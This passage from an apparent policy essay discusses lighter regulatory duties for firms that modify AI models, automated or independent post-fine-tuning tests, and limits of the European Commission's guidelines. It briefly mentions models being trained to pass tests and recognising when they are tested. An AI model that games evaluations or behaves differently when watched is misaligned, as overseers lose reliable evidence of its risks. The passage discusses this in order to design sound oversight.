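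Hacker and Holweg also propose duties lighter than a full provider's. Firms that make substantial modifications would evaluate the risks before release, in proportion to the change. Firms that make minor modifications would do a consequence scan and keep records. Small firms could rely on templates and codes of conduct. A short test would fit into the duties for minor modifications if someone else designed it.

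Developers that offer fine-tuning as an online service could run the test automatically on every customer's version. For open models, an independent body could test versions that firms upload and send back the results, so that some of the questions could stay secret. Secret questions make it harder to train a model to pass, but they don't stop a model from recognising that it is in a test. Questions taken from real conversations, with users' consent, would help more with that. Monitoring after release would still matter, particularly for the most capable models.

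The Commission couldn't introduce all of this by rewriting its guidelines. It could say that a bad test result is evidence of a significant change, but the current legal test covers only generality, capabilities and systemic risk. The guidelines also can't impose a provider's duties on other firms, and most of the firms that would have to run the short test aren't providers.
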